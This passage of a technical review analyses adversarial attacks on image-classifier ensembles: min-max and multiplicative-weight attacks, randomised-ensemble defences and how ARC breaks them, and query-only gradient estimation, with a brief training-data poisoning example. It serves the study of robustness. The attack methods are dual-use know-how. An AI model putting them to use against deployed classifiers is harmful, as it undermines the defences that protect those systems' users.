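The size limit matters more for the comparison. When Wang and colleagues repeated the L∞ attack with other limits, min-max always did about as well as equal weights or better, and its advantage was largest at moderate limits, 0.15 to 0.25 on MNIST and 0.03 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. All three L∞ limits in the table fall within those ranges. Very small perturbations fool few models whatever the weights, and equal weights are enough when the limit is large.

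### Gains on hard models and losses on easy ones

Under the L∞ attack on MNIST with equal weights, A and B correctly classify only 1.05% and 0.07% of the perturbed images, but C and D still correctly classify 41.10% and 35.03%. C's accuracy alone keeps the share of images that fool every model below 59%. Min-max lowers accuracy to 7.39% on C and 5.81% on D, while raising it to 2.47% on A and 0.37% on B. On average, accuracy falls by 31.5 points on the two models that are hard to fool and rises by 0.86 points on the two easy ones.

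The trade is less favourable under the L0 limit on CIFAR-10. Learned weights lower the accuracy of model A from 27.86% to 18.74%, but raise that of B from 3.15% to 8.66%, C from 5.16% to 9.64% and D from 6.17% to 9.70%. The all-model success rate rises by six points, but the average over the four models drops by about a point, so an attacker who only needs to fool one of them chosen at random would do slightly better with equal weights.

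Model A is the hardest model to fool in both CIFAR-10 ensembles under every norm. Under the equal-weight attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03, it classifies 25.75% of the images correctly, compared with 2.59% for VGG16, 1.66% for ResNet50 and 2.27% for GoogLeNet. The last three figures add up to 6.52%, so the attack fools all three larger networks on at least 93% of images. Nearly all the room for improvement is on Model A, a fully connected network that gets almost half of the unperturbed images wrong. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about ensembles of modern networks that are about equally hard to fool.

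### Better fixed weights

Equal weights are a weak baseline if the attacker knows that some models are harder to attack than others, so Wang and colleagues tried several other fixed schemes under the L∞ limits. Two schemes drop some models and weight the rest equally. Another keeps equal weights but clips each loss at −40 instead of −50. A fourth uses weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 for A to D, chosen from prior knowledge of which models are robust. The last runs a new attack with weights fixed at the averages that the min-max attack settled on. On MNIST those averages were 0.080, 0.076, 0.541 and 0.303.

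The first table gives each MNIST model's accuracy on the perturbed images and the all-model success rate. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker.

| Weights on MNIST | A | B | C | D | All-model success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| C and D only | 60.37% | 19.55% | 15.10% | 1.87% | 29.32% |
| A, C and D only | 0.46% | 21.57% | 25.36% | 13.84% | 53.39% |
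| Equal, tighter clip | 0.66% | 0.03% | 23.43% | 13.23% | 71.54% |
| Prior knowledge | 1.57% | 0.24% | 17.67% | 13.74% | 74.34% |
| Learned, held constant | 10.58% | 0.39% | 9.28% | 10.05% | 77.84% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

The CIFAR-10 results follow the same format.

| Weights on CIFAR-10 | A | B | C | D | All-model success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19.69% | 1.55% | 5.61% | 4.26% | 73.29% |
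| B, C and D only | 42.12% | 1.63% | 5.93% | 4.42% | 51.63% |
| A, C and D only | 13.33% | 32.41% | 4.83% | 5.44% | 56.89% |
| Equal, tighter clip | 11.13% | 3.75% | 6.66% | 6.02% | 77.82% |
| Prior knowledge | 19.72% | 2.30% | 4.38% | 4.29% | 73.45% |
| Learned, held constant | 7.36% | 4.48% | 5.03% | 6.70% | 81.04% |
| Min-max | 7.21% | 2.68% | 4.74% | 4.59% | 84.36% |

The paper also reports an average success rate for each scheme, but the CIFAR-10 column repeats the MNIST values for all five schemes between equal weights and min-max. The correct averages can be calculated from the per-model accuracies. For the constant learned weights, the CIFAR-10 average is 94.11%, not the printed 92.43%.

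Leaving models out of the attack mostly weakens it, because a perturbation built without a model often fails to fool that model. On MNIST, when the attack targets only C and D, A still classifies 60% of images correctly. This attack also does worse on C than min-max does, even though min-max has to fool two more models. Equal weights work poorly even for this pair, since the attack reduces D's accuracy to 1.87% but C's only to 15.10%.

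On CIFAR-10, some of these schemes are poor tests of what a knowledgeable attacker could do. One of them drops A, the hardest model to attack. The paper gives only one set of prior weights, based on the order C, D, A, B, which fits the MNIST attack. If Wang and colleagues also used these weights on CIFAR-10, they lowered A's weight from 0.25 to 0.2, when a fair test would have given A the largest weight. That would explain why the scheme did no better than equal weights.

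With equal weights, moving the clip from −50 to −40 raises the all-model rate on MNIST by 23 points, more than half of what min-max gains. On CIFAR-10, the same change achieves about two fifths of min-max's gain. Wang and colleagues write that min-max beats this method even after careful tuning, but −40 is the only tighter clip they report. A clip just below zero, which was enough for equal weights to fool both models in the earlier example, might do better. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much of min-max's advantage comes from learning the weights and how much from the choice of $\kappa$.

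### What the constant weights show

Holding the learned weights constant achieves about 70% of the min-max gain over equal weights on both datasets, so an attacker can get most of the improvement by using one good set of weights for every image. Learning those weights requires running the min-max attack first, but perhaps only on a sample of images. After that, the attack would take no more computation than equal-weight PGD.

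The remaining gap is 12 points on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence for adjusting the weights during the attack. But the constant weights seem to be an average over images, so the comparison changes two things at once. The min-max attack can use different weights for different images, and it can also change them between steps on a single image.

With its weight fixed at its average of 0.080, model A on MNIST still classifies 10.58% of images correctly, against 2.47% under min-max. A may be unusually hard to fool on a minority of images and need a much larger weight there, which the average hides. Another possibility is that A needs a large weight only briefly during each attack.

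One way to separate the two would be to run the min-max attack on each image, then attack it again with the weights fixed at their final values for that image. If the second attack did as well as the first, the benefit would come from fitting the weights to the image, but if it did worse, changing the weights during the attack would matter too. The earlier two-model example gives some reason to expect a worse result, because even the correct final weights left a tie between perturbations that fooled both models and perturbations that fooled only one.

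On MNIST, the weight of model D starts at 0.25, rises to 0.45 while the attack has little success against D, and falls to about 0.3 once the attack has made progress. The constant weight of 0.303 is close to the final value, so an attack that uses it never gives D the extra weight early on. D classifies 10.05% of images correctly under the constant weights and 5.81% under min-max. This is consistent with the idea that timing matters, though differences between images could produce the same result.

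### Weights as a measure of difficulty

Wang and colleagues also treat the final weights as a ranking of the models' robustness. On MNIST the order is C, D, A, B, and they point out that the accuracies under the min-max attack have the same order. This agreement is weak evidence, because the algorithm moves weight towards models with larger remaining losses. Those are usually the models the attack has fooled least often, so the two rankings are bound to be similar.

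The equal-weight attack gives a more independent check, because the learned weights had no influence on it, and it produces the same order, with C and D far above A and B. Attacks on each model separately agree only partly. The supplement reports accuracies under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient. At the same L∞ limit of 0.2, C classifies 63% of MNIST images correctly, D 56%, B 51% and A 19%. B looks much more robust than A here, yet their average weights are almost equal, at 0.080 for A and 0.076 for B. FGSM is a weak attack, and 50 steps of equal-weight PGD reduce B's accuracy to almost zero, so the weights may well be the better guide to B, but they are too close to establish whether A or B is more robust.

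The ranking also depends on the norm. With equal weights under the L1 limit on MNIST, model A classifies 20.79% of images correctly, nearly as many as C and three times as many as D. Under the L∞ limit, A is one of the two models that are easy to fool. Each weight therefore describes how hard a model is to fool with one kind of perturbation, at one size, when it is attacked together with particular other models. The weight also depends on the scale of each model's logits, as the section on the algorithm explained.

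That last problem disappears when the weights are assigned to images instead of models, because all the losses then come from the same network. Wang and colleagues attacked groups of five CIFAR-10 images with one perturbation per group. Averaged over four classifiers, min-max raised the share of groups in which every image fooled the classifier from 42.5% to 54.1%. Relative lifts are especially misleading in this experiment. For groups of ten on GoogLeNet, the paper reports a 600% lift for a rise from 0.40% to 2.40%, but the correct figure is 500%.

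The supplement shows twenty groups of five MNIST digits, with the weight of each image and the smallest change that fools the network on that image alone. Under the L∞ norm, the image with the largest weight is also the hardest to attack alone in 17 of the 20 groups, counting one tie. Under the L2 norm, this is true in only 10 groups, still more than the 4 expected by chance. In three groups, the image that needs the largest L2 change gets zero weight. Some mismatch is natural, because a perturbation that works on the other images may also work on an image that is hard to attack alone. The weights measure how hard each image is to attack within the group, which is what the attack needs, and only roughly how hard it is to attack alone.

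Min-max can learn a weight for each transformation of an image, such as a flip, a crop or a change in brightness. On average over four CIFAR-10 classifiers, 67.1% of images fooled the classifier in all six versions with learned weights, compared with 61.4% with fixed weights.

### Later tests

A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 replication of the ensemble experiments and no larger test of the same attack, though one may exist. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still averages the logits of three ImageNet-type networks with equal weights, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) does the same with pairs of networks. Both attacks are mainly designed to transfer to other models, so their use of equal weights is not evidence against learned weights for an attacker who has full access to every target model.

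## Randomised attacks found by multiplicative weights

APGDA produces one perturbation per image, but for some images no allowed perturbation fools every model. For these cases, Perdomo and Singer give the attacker a list of perturbations to draw from at random. They treat the attack as a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A learner picks one of several classifiers, an attacker picks a perturbation, and the attacker wins if the classifier misclassifies the perturbed image.

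### Two models that pull in opposite directions

Suppose the perturbation is a single number $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and two models have the losses

$$F_1=0.5-\delta,\qquad F_2=0.5+\delta$$

Model 1 errs when $\delta$ is above 0.5 and model 2 errs when it is below −0.5, so no perturbation fools both. The min-max attack minimises the larger of the two losses, $0.5+|\delta|$, so it chooses $\delta=0$, which fools neither model. Choosing 1 or −1 fools one model, but a learner who knows the choice can use the other.

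A randomised attack is a probability distribution over perturbations. For example, if the attacker flips a coin to choose between −1 and 1, each model errs half the time. The learner can't change this if it must pick a model before seeing the result of the flip.

The coin flip doesn't lower the average losses. Model 1's loss is −0.5 at one end and 1.5 at the other, which averages to 0.5, the same as at $\delta=0$. Randomising helps only when the attacker counts errors. Even then, it doesn't raise the all-model success rate, because every draw still leaves one model correct. It benefits an attacker who will face one of the models but doesn't know which.

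### Who moves first

Let $e_i(\delta)$ be 1 if model $i$ errs under the perturbation $\delta$ and 0 if it doesn't. The model weights $w_i$ now have a second meaning, as the probabilities with which the learner picks each model. Two versions of the game differ only in the order of play:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\min_{w}\,\sum_{i}w_ie_i(\delta)\;\le\;\min_{w}\,\max_{\delta}\,\sum_{i}w_ie_i(\delta)$$

On the left, the attacker commits to a perturbation and the learner responds. In the example, this gives the attacker 0, because every perturbation leaves one model unfooled. On the right, the learner commits to its probabilities and the attacker responds by fooling the more likely model. The learner therefore does best with an even split, which gives the attacker ½.

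This inequality, called weak duality, holds in every such game because the player who moves second can respond to the other's choice. The order can matter a great deal for an attacker with a single perturbation. A perturbation tuned to known probabilities may fool the learner half the time, but it is not guaranteed to fool the learner at all if the learner can change those probabilities afterwards.

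Allowing the attacker to randomise closes the gap. There are at most $2^K$ combinations of right and wrong answers from $K$ models, so the game is effectively finite and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies:

$$\max_{Q}\,\min_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\,[e_i(\delta)]\;=\;\min_{w}\,\max_{\delta}\,\sum_{i}w_ie_i(\delta)$$

Here $Q$ is a randomised attack, and the common number is the value of the game, $V$. In the example $V=½$, and the coin flip achieves it.

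Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study a larger game in which the defender can choose any continuous binary classifier and the attacker perturbs the whole data distribution. They prove that this game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises, as long as the attacker faces a small penalty for unnecessary perturbations. The best attack moves inputs just across the decision boundary. The best classifier for those moved inputs then changes its answer there, so the attack is no longer the best one.

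Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and prove that the gap disappears in the larger game too, for bounded losses that satisfy a mild continuity condition. In their motivating example, which resembles the opposed models, an input at 0 can move to −1 and fool one classifier, or to 1 and fool the other. They also point out that against a fixed mixture of classifiers, some deterministic attack is always as good as any randomised one, so an attacker who knows the learner's probabilities, and knows that they won't change, doesn't need to randomise.

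### The algorithm

Perdomo and Singer find the randomised attack with multiplicative weight updates, a method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to zero-sum games in the 1990s. The weights start equal, and each of $T$ rounds has two steps. The attacker first computes a best response to the current weights, which is the perturbation that fools the largest total weight of models:

$$\delta_t\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{X}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_ie_i(\delta)$$

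The algorithm stores $\delta_t$, multiplies the weight of every model that $\delta_t$ fooled by $1-\eta$, and rescales the weights to sum to one:

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w_i\,(1-\eta)^{e_i(\delta_t)}}{\sum_{j}w_j\,(1-\eta)^{e_j(\delta_t)}}$$

After the last round, the attacker draws one of the $T$ stored perturbations, each with probability $1/T$.

With the opposed models and $\eta=½$, fooling either model is equally good in the first round. Suppose the attacker picks $\delta=1$, which fools model 1. The weights become (1/3, 2/3), so the best response in the second round is to fool model 2, for instance with $\delta=-1$. That returns the weights to (½, ½), and the cycle repeats. After any even number of rounds, half the stored perturbations are 1 and half are −1, so a uniform draw from them is the optimal coin flip. The weights never settle, but this doesn't matter because the attack draws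 from all the stored perturbations instead of using only the last one.

The proof that this works in general is short. Each $\delta_t$ is a best response, so it fools at least a weight of $V$ under the weights of its round. Multiplicative updates also have a known guarantee, for $\eta$ up to ½. Averaged over the rounds, the learner's error rate exceeds that of any one model by at most $\eta+\ln K/(\eta T)$. Every model must therefore err on at least

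$$V-\eta-\frac{\ln K}{\eta T}$$

of the stored perturbations, as a share of the total. To get within $\rho$ of the optimal value, the attacker can set $\eta=\rho/2$ and run $T=4\ln K/\rho^2$ rounds, which makes each of the last two terms equal to $\rho/2$. (Perdomo and Singer write $\delta$ for this accuracy.)

The bound grows logarithmically with the number of models, so going from 5 models to 25 only doubles the number of rounds. Halving $\rho$ quadruples it. For five models and $\rho=0.1$, the bound is 644 rounds. Perdomo and Singer ran 30, which guarantees a result only within 0.46 of the value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that the method converges much faster in practice than the bound suggests.

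This algorithm solves a complete attack in every round and carries only the weights over to the next. APGDA instead improves a single perturbation by one gradient step per weight update. On the neural networks, each round took 40 PGD steps, so 30 rounds took 1,200 steps per image, compared with 50 in the main APGDA experiments.

### Finding a best response

The guarantee assumes that the attacker can find the true best response. Perdomo and Singer give an exact method for linear classifiers. With $K$ classifiers and $k$ labels, there are at most $k^K$ combinations of predicted labels, each corresponding to a region of the input space. For linear classifiers these regions are convex, so a quadratic program can find the smallest perturbation that reaches each one. The attacker solves all the programs, discards the regions beyond the perturbation limit, and picks the one where the fooled models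 have the most total weight. Five classifiers with three labels give up to 243 regions, which is manageable, but the bound grows exponentially with $K$.

They also prove an NP-completeness result and present it as showing that best responses are hard to compute when there are many classifiers. But the theorem is about a different task, finding a perturbation for which the weights of the fooled classifiers add up to exactly a given number $B$. The proof uses Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. It makes each number the weight of a classifier that depends on a single coordinate, so the attacker can fool any subset of the classifiers, and reaching exactly $B$ means solving Subset Sum. The best response is trivial in this construction, because one small perturbation fools every classifier at once.

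The conclusion still holds for another reason. Fooling linear classifiers with the largest possible total weight includes the problem of satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible, which is a standard NP-hard problem. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) prove that it is also NP-hard to decide whether any randomised attack achieves a given expected loss against every classifier in a set. They encode the question for exact solvers, which either compute an optimal attack or prove that the target is unreachable, and they use a prototype to verify several neural-network ensembles.

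For larger problems, Perdomo and Singer run PGD on the zero-clipped losses from the first section. For linear classifiers, this works with any positive weights whenever a common perturbation exists. It takes on the order of $\epsilon^2/\rho^2$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the perturbation's size and $\rho$ is now the accuracy of the loss.

If no single perturbation fools every model, the same loss can lead PGD to one that fools none. For example, suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular decision boundaries, each at a distance of 0.8 from the input, and the L2 limit is 1. The attacker can fool either classifier by moving straight towards its boundary, but fooling both would take a perturbation of length 1.13, which exceeds the limit. With equal weights, the clipped loss is lowest on the diagonal between the two directions, where the perturbation moves 0.71 towards each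 boundary and crosses neither. The average clipped distance left is 0.09 there, compared with 0.4 after a full step towards one boundary, even though the full step fools one classifier.

Multiplicative weights don't correct this mistake. The two models have equal losses on the diagonal, so the weights stay equal and the algorithm stores the same useless perturbation every round.

For neural networks, the loss is a function of the margin $z$:

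$$\ell(z)=\max\Bigl(0,\;\frac{2}{1+e^{-z}}-1\Bigr)$$

The loss $\ell$ is zero when the model errs, 0.76 at a margin of 2, and almost 1 at a margin of 10. Its slope at a margin of 10 is close to zero, so a model far from erring has little effect on the direction of the next step. The attack therefore mostly targets models near their decision boundaries. This suits an attacker who is counting errors, since there is little point in using the perturbation budget on a model that can't be made to err. APGDA's margin loss tends to do the opposite, because it gives a large weight to a model with a large margin. In the weight update, Perdomo and Singer replace $e_i$ with $1-\ell$, so a model that comes close to erring loses some of its weight too.

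### Tests on ImageNet and MNIST

Perdomo and Singer attacked five pretrained ImageNet networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG13, VGG19 with batch normalisation, and DenseNet161) on 100 images that all five classified correctly, with an L2 limit of 0.8. They also trained two sets of five linear classifiers on MNIST, one set to separate three digits and one set to separate two. Each linear classifier saw only a random quarter of the pixels, so their decision boundaries were very different.

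The table shows how often the most resistant model still answered correctly on each image, averaged over the images. Lower is better for the attacker. The most resistant model can differ from image to image. The number is 100% minus the all-model success rate for an attack with a single perturbation, and an expected accuracy for a randomised attack.

| Attack | ImageNet, five networks | MNIST, three digits | MNIST, two digits |
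|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on one model | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Averaged ensemble | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| One equal-weight best response, by PGD | 36% | not reported | not reported |
| One equal-weight best response, exact | not available | 30% | 34% |
| 30 rounds of weight updates, by PGD | 24.2% | 52% | 42% |
| 30 rounds of weight updates, exact | not available | 16.8% | 15% |

On ImageNet, most of the improvement comes before the weights change. A single best response to equal weights lowers the figure from 55% to 36%, and the weight updates lower it by another 11.8 points.

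The first step, from the ensemble attack to the best response, is hard to attribute to the loss alone, because the optimiser and the number of iterations also changed and no experiment separates these effects. The ensemble attack averaged the networks' logits and used a momentum method whose standard setting is 5 iterations, although Perdomo and Singer also tried nearby settings and reported the best result. The best response averaged separate losses and ran 40 iterations of PGD. There is still good reason to expect the loss to matter. In an averaged ensemble, a model that already errs keeps contributing to the gradient until the whole ensemble errs, whereas a clipped loss drops that model from the sum.

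The second step is a cleaner comparison, because both attacks use the same loss and the same PGD. They still differ in computation, since the full algorithm runs 30 attacks on each image and the baseline runs one. Some later rounds may simply have found a common perturbation that the first one missed. Giving the baseline 30 random restarts would have tested this.

The average accuracy over the five networks fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 15.1%. The weight updates therefore added few errors in total and mostly spread them more evenly, so that no single network was correct as often. The equal-weight best response is nearly as damaging as the full algorithm against a learner who picks among the five networks with equal probability.

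For three digits on MNIST, the exact best response fails to fool all five classifiers at once on 30 of the 100 images, so no allowed perturbation could. On the other 70, every round of the exact algorithm finds a common perturbation. All of the 16.8% therefore comes from those 30 images, where randomising reduces the most resistant classifier's accuracy to 56% on average, from 100% against any single perturbation.

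On the same task, the PGD version still left 52% after 30 rounds, much worse than one exact best response with equal weights. Perdomo and Singer note that weight updates brought little benefit with PGD in the two-digit test. One possible reason is that classifiers that use mostly different pixels have nearly perpendicular boundaries, so PGD may divide its budget among them and stop just short of each one. In these tests, the quality of the best response mattered more than the weights. Perdomo and Singer chose size limits between the smallest and largest distances to a decision boundary, the range in which the methods can differ.

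Other attacks needed larger perturbations to match the 16.8%. The averaged ensemble needed an L2 limit of 2.1 instead of 1.3, and the exact equal-weight response needed 1.57. An attack on one classifier left the figure at 99% even at a limit of 40, because the other classifiers did not use most of the pixels it changed.

The uniform draw may also make poor use of the perturbations the algorithm finds. By the standard theory of finite games, some optimal randomised attack on $K$ models and one input uses at most $K$ perturbations. An attacker could therefore record which of the five networks each of the 30 stored perturbations fools, then use linear programming to find the best probabilities for drawing them. The result could never be worse than a uniform draw. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this idea on a larger scale, using a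 linear program to solve, in polynomial time, a game between existing attacks and existing defences.

### Attacks on randomised ensembles

The same game-theoretic reasoning leads the learner to randomise too. Pinot and colleagues built a randomised defence from two networks. They trained the first with ordinary adversarial training and the second on adversarial examples made for the first. The defence picks one network at random for each input. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

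The improvement came from a weak attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, examined the adapted PGD, which raises the expected cross-entropy of the mixture. For linear classifiers, they prove that each step of this attack is the same as a PGD step against an auxiliary classifier, which need not be in the ensemble. The attack can therefore miss a perturbation that fools one of the classifiers in the ensemble, even when every classifier classifies the original input correctly.

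The perpendicular classifiers also show the problem with cross-entropy. If each classifier's score is the distance to its boundary, the expected cross-entropy is 0.65 on the diagonal, where neither errs, and 0.58 after a full step towards one boundary, where one errs. Better optimisation doesn't help, because cross-entropy is the wrong quantity to maximise. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same pattern in practice. Their CIFAR-10 ensemble was slightly more accurate under PGD with 10 random restarts (62.95%) than under plain PGD (61.10%).

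Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers in order of probability. For each one, it estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary and, if the boundary is within reach, adds enough of that direction to the current perturbation to cross it. It then scales the result to the size limit and keeps it only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For binary linear classifiers that all start out correct, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them if such a perturbation exists, though not necessarily the best one. For neural networks, it repeats the procedure in small steps, using a linear approximation each time.

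ARC lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a random mixture of two ResNet-20 networks, trained by the method of Pinot and colleagues, to 40.7% under an L∞ limit of 8/255. The first network alone, which had ordinary adversarial training, had 45.7% accuracy under PGD. The mixture was less accurate under attack than the first network alone in all sixteen combinations of architecture, dataset and norm that Dbouk and Shanbhag list. When they varied the probability of choosing each network and measured the results with ARC, using only the first network was always best.

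Another of their ensembles comes closer to the opposed models. Its three networks were trained to have different weaknesses, and each kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations made for the others but almost none on perturbations made for itself. When each network was equally likely to be picked, accuracy was 43.4% under adapted PGD and 14.9% under ARC. ARC assumes the probabilities are known, so it computes a best response rather than a full randomised attack. It could replace PGD inside Perdomo and Singer's algorithm, where the linear tests suggest that a better best response would help most.

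Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers is more robust than either one. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier, and let $s$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either but not both with the same perturbation. Randomising helps if and only if

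$$s>|r_1-r_2|$$

and the best probabilities are then always ½ and ½, which leaves an error rate of $(r_1+r_2-s)/2$. For instance, if the attacker can fool the classifiers on 50% and 55% of inputs and $s$ is 15%, an even mixture lowers the error rate to 45%. If $s$ is below 5%, the learner should just use the better classifier.

The opposed models are the extreme case. The attacker can fool each of them on every input but never both together, so $r_1=r_2=s=1$ and mixing halves the error rate, which is the best any mixture of two classifiers can do. Real networks are usually far from this extreme, since a perturbation that fools one often fools the other. The condition also explains why the earlier defence failed. An attacker could fool its second network on every input, which made the difference between $r_1$ and $r_2$ large. Under the theorem, the reported optimum of 0.9 and 0.1 can't be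 a unique best choice.

Whether a learner needs to randomise depends on which single classifiers are available. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better against their penalised attacker. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, find the conditions under which a mixture of classifiers from a fixed set beats every member of the set. They also prove that for any randomised binary classifier, some deterministic one does better. That classifier can lie outside the original set, so a learner who has only a few trained networks may still gain from mixing them. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study the question for more than two classes on discrete data distributions.

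*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) sets out two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that existing attacks don't have both. Defences that use classifier randomisation were still appearing in 2026, including the ensemble in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which was presented at a security workshop.

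## Attacking through queries alone

APGDA needs gradients, so it can't attack a model that only returns scores for the images it receives. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, keep APGDA's alternating steps but estimate the perturbation's gradient from those scores. Their method is called ZO-Min-Max, after zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values. The attacker still needs numerical scores to compute the margin loss, so a model that returns only its top label doesn't give enough information.

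Other gradient-free min-max methods existed, but they didn't scale to images. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past queries, becomes too slow beyond a small number of variables. Liu and colleagues also mention COBYLA, a standard solver, but its SciPy version accepts at most 65,536 variables, fewer than a single ImageNet image has.

### Estimating a gradient from random directions

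Let $h(\delta)$ be the weighted sum of attack losses with the weights held fixed. The attacker draws $q$ random directions $u_j$ of length 1, moves a short distance $\tau$ along each, and records how much the loss changes:

$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}d\;\frac{h(\delta+\tau u_j)-h(\delta)}{\tau}\;u_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the perturbation, and $q$ is now the number of directions, not the condition number. (The paper's symbol for $\tau$ is $\mu$.) The fraction approximates the slope along one direction. The factor $d$ compensates for each random direction capturing only a small part of the gradient.

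For example, the loss $3a+4b$ has gradient (3, 4). The direction (1, 0) has slope 3 and gives the estimate (6, 0), and the direction (0, 1) gives (0, 8). The average of these estimates is (3, 4). But an estimate from one direction can be far off. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives (6, 8), twice the true gradient, and (0.8, −0.6) gives zero.

The estimate has a small bias. Averaged over all directions, it equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which at each point is the mean of the original loss over a ball of radius $\tau$ around that point. Take the one-variable loss $\max(0,\delta)$ with $\tau=0.1$. At $\delta=0.05$ the true slope is 1, but the estimate averages 0.75 because a step to the left crosses the kink at zero. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, the bias is at most $\tau dL/2$, so the attacker can reduce it by choosing a smaller $\tau$.

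However, a very small $\tau$ causes a practical problem. Liu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.005. At Inception-V3's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, $d$ is 268,203, so a move of that length changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00001, while neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. A service that accepts only 8-bit images would round away the change in nearly every pixel, so the attack in this form needs a model that accepts unrounded values.

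The variance is a bigger problem than the bias. For a linear loss, the expected squared error is $(d-1)/q$ times the squared length of the gradient. With $d=268{,}203$ and $q=10$, the typical error is 164 times as long as the gradient, so each estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The attack can still make progress because the errors mostly cancel over successive steps, while the small components along the gradient add up.

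Using more directions reduces the variance but requires more queries. Each estimate uses the loss at the current point and at $q$ nearby points, so $q=10$ takes 11 evaluations. Estimating the slope along every coordinate separately would take 268,204. *ZOO* (2017), which describes an early query-only attack on single models, says that plain gradient descent with a gradient estimated one coordinate at a time is impractical for large images because it needs so many evaluations.

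### Why the weights need no estimate

The attacker can compute the losses from the models' scores, and the gradient for the weights depends only on those losses, the current weights and the penalty. ZO-Min-Max can therefore take the same projected ascent step on the weights as APGDA. Liu and colleagues call this a one-sided black-box problem because only the perturbation's gradient is hidden.

The weight step doesn't add queries, because it uses the same losses that the next gradient estimate starts from. If the attacker records each model's loss separately at every nearby point, one set of queries gives an estimated gradient for each model, and the attacker can combine these estimates with any weights.

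In a second application, the attacker sees neither gradient and corrupts 15% of the training data of a logistic regression model without knowing what kind of model it is. The data have $d = 100$ features, and Liu and colleagues used $q = 5$ random directions per gradient estimate. The attack lowered test accuracy from 94% to below 70%, about as much as an attack with exact gradients did. Estimating gradients is much easier here than in an ImageNet attack, where $d/q$ is over a thousand times larger.

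### The error that remains

For the one-sided problem, Liu and colleagues prove a convergence rate of

$$O\Bigl(\frac1T+\frac1b+\frac dq\Bigr)$$

This bounds the expected squared distance from stationarity at a randomly chosen iterate. $T$ is the number of iterations, $b$ is the number of examples sampled for each estimate, and $d$ and $q$ are the number of variables and directions as before. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that the objective is strongly concave in the weights (which the penalty ensures), and that $\tau$ is at most the smaller of $1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt T$.

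Only the first term shrinks as the attack runs longer. The other two come from the noise in each estimate, and the bound on that noise stays constant across iterations when $b$ and $q$ are fixed.

Noise in the gradient estimates keeps the attack from settling at the best perturbation. Suppose the loss is $-a$ and the perturbation $(a,b)$ may have an L2 length of at most 1, so the best perturbation is (1, 0). The true gradient is (−1, 0), and an exact step from the best point leaves it unchanged after projection. But if the attacker estimates the gradient from a single direction at 45 degrees, the estimate is (−1, −1). A step of size 0.1 then goes to (1.1, 0.1), which projects to about (0.996, 0.091), away from the solution. Other random directions will keep disturbing the perturbation however long the attack runs.

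This happens because the solution lies on the boundary of the allowed set, where the gradient isn't zero. Perturbations often end up there because the attack uses the maximum size allowed. The error of a gradient estimate is roughly proportional to the gradient's length, so the noise would fade near a smooth minimum inside the set, but not on the boundary. Liu and colleagues note that the same gap exists for projected zeroth-order methods with a single objective, and that their convergence rate is worse than known rates for simpler unconstrained problems.

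In the ImageNet experiment, the attack uses every image in every estimate, so there is no sampling error and only the directions add noise. But with ten directions, $d/q$ is about 26,800. To bring it below 1, the attacker would need more than 268,203 directions, and estimating every coordinate separately would then take about as many queries and be far more accurate. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for ten directions, and only experiments support using so few.

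Later work bounds the total number of queries needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. For strongly concave problems, *Zeroth-Order Alternating Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms* (2022) cites a bound that grows in proportion to the number of variables, $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the fifth power of the condition number. Without the penalty, the problem is no longer strongly concave. For that case, *Derivative-free Alternating Projection Algorithms for General Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2021) proves a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^4$.

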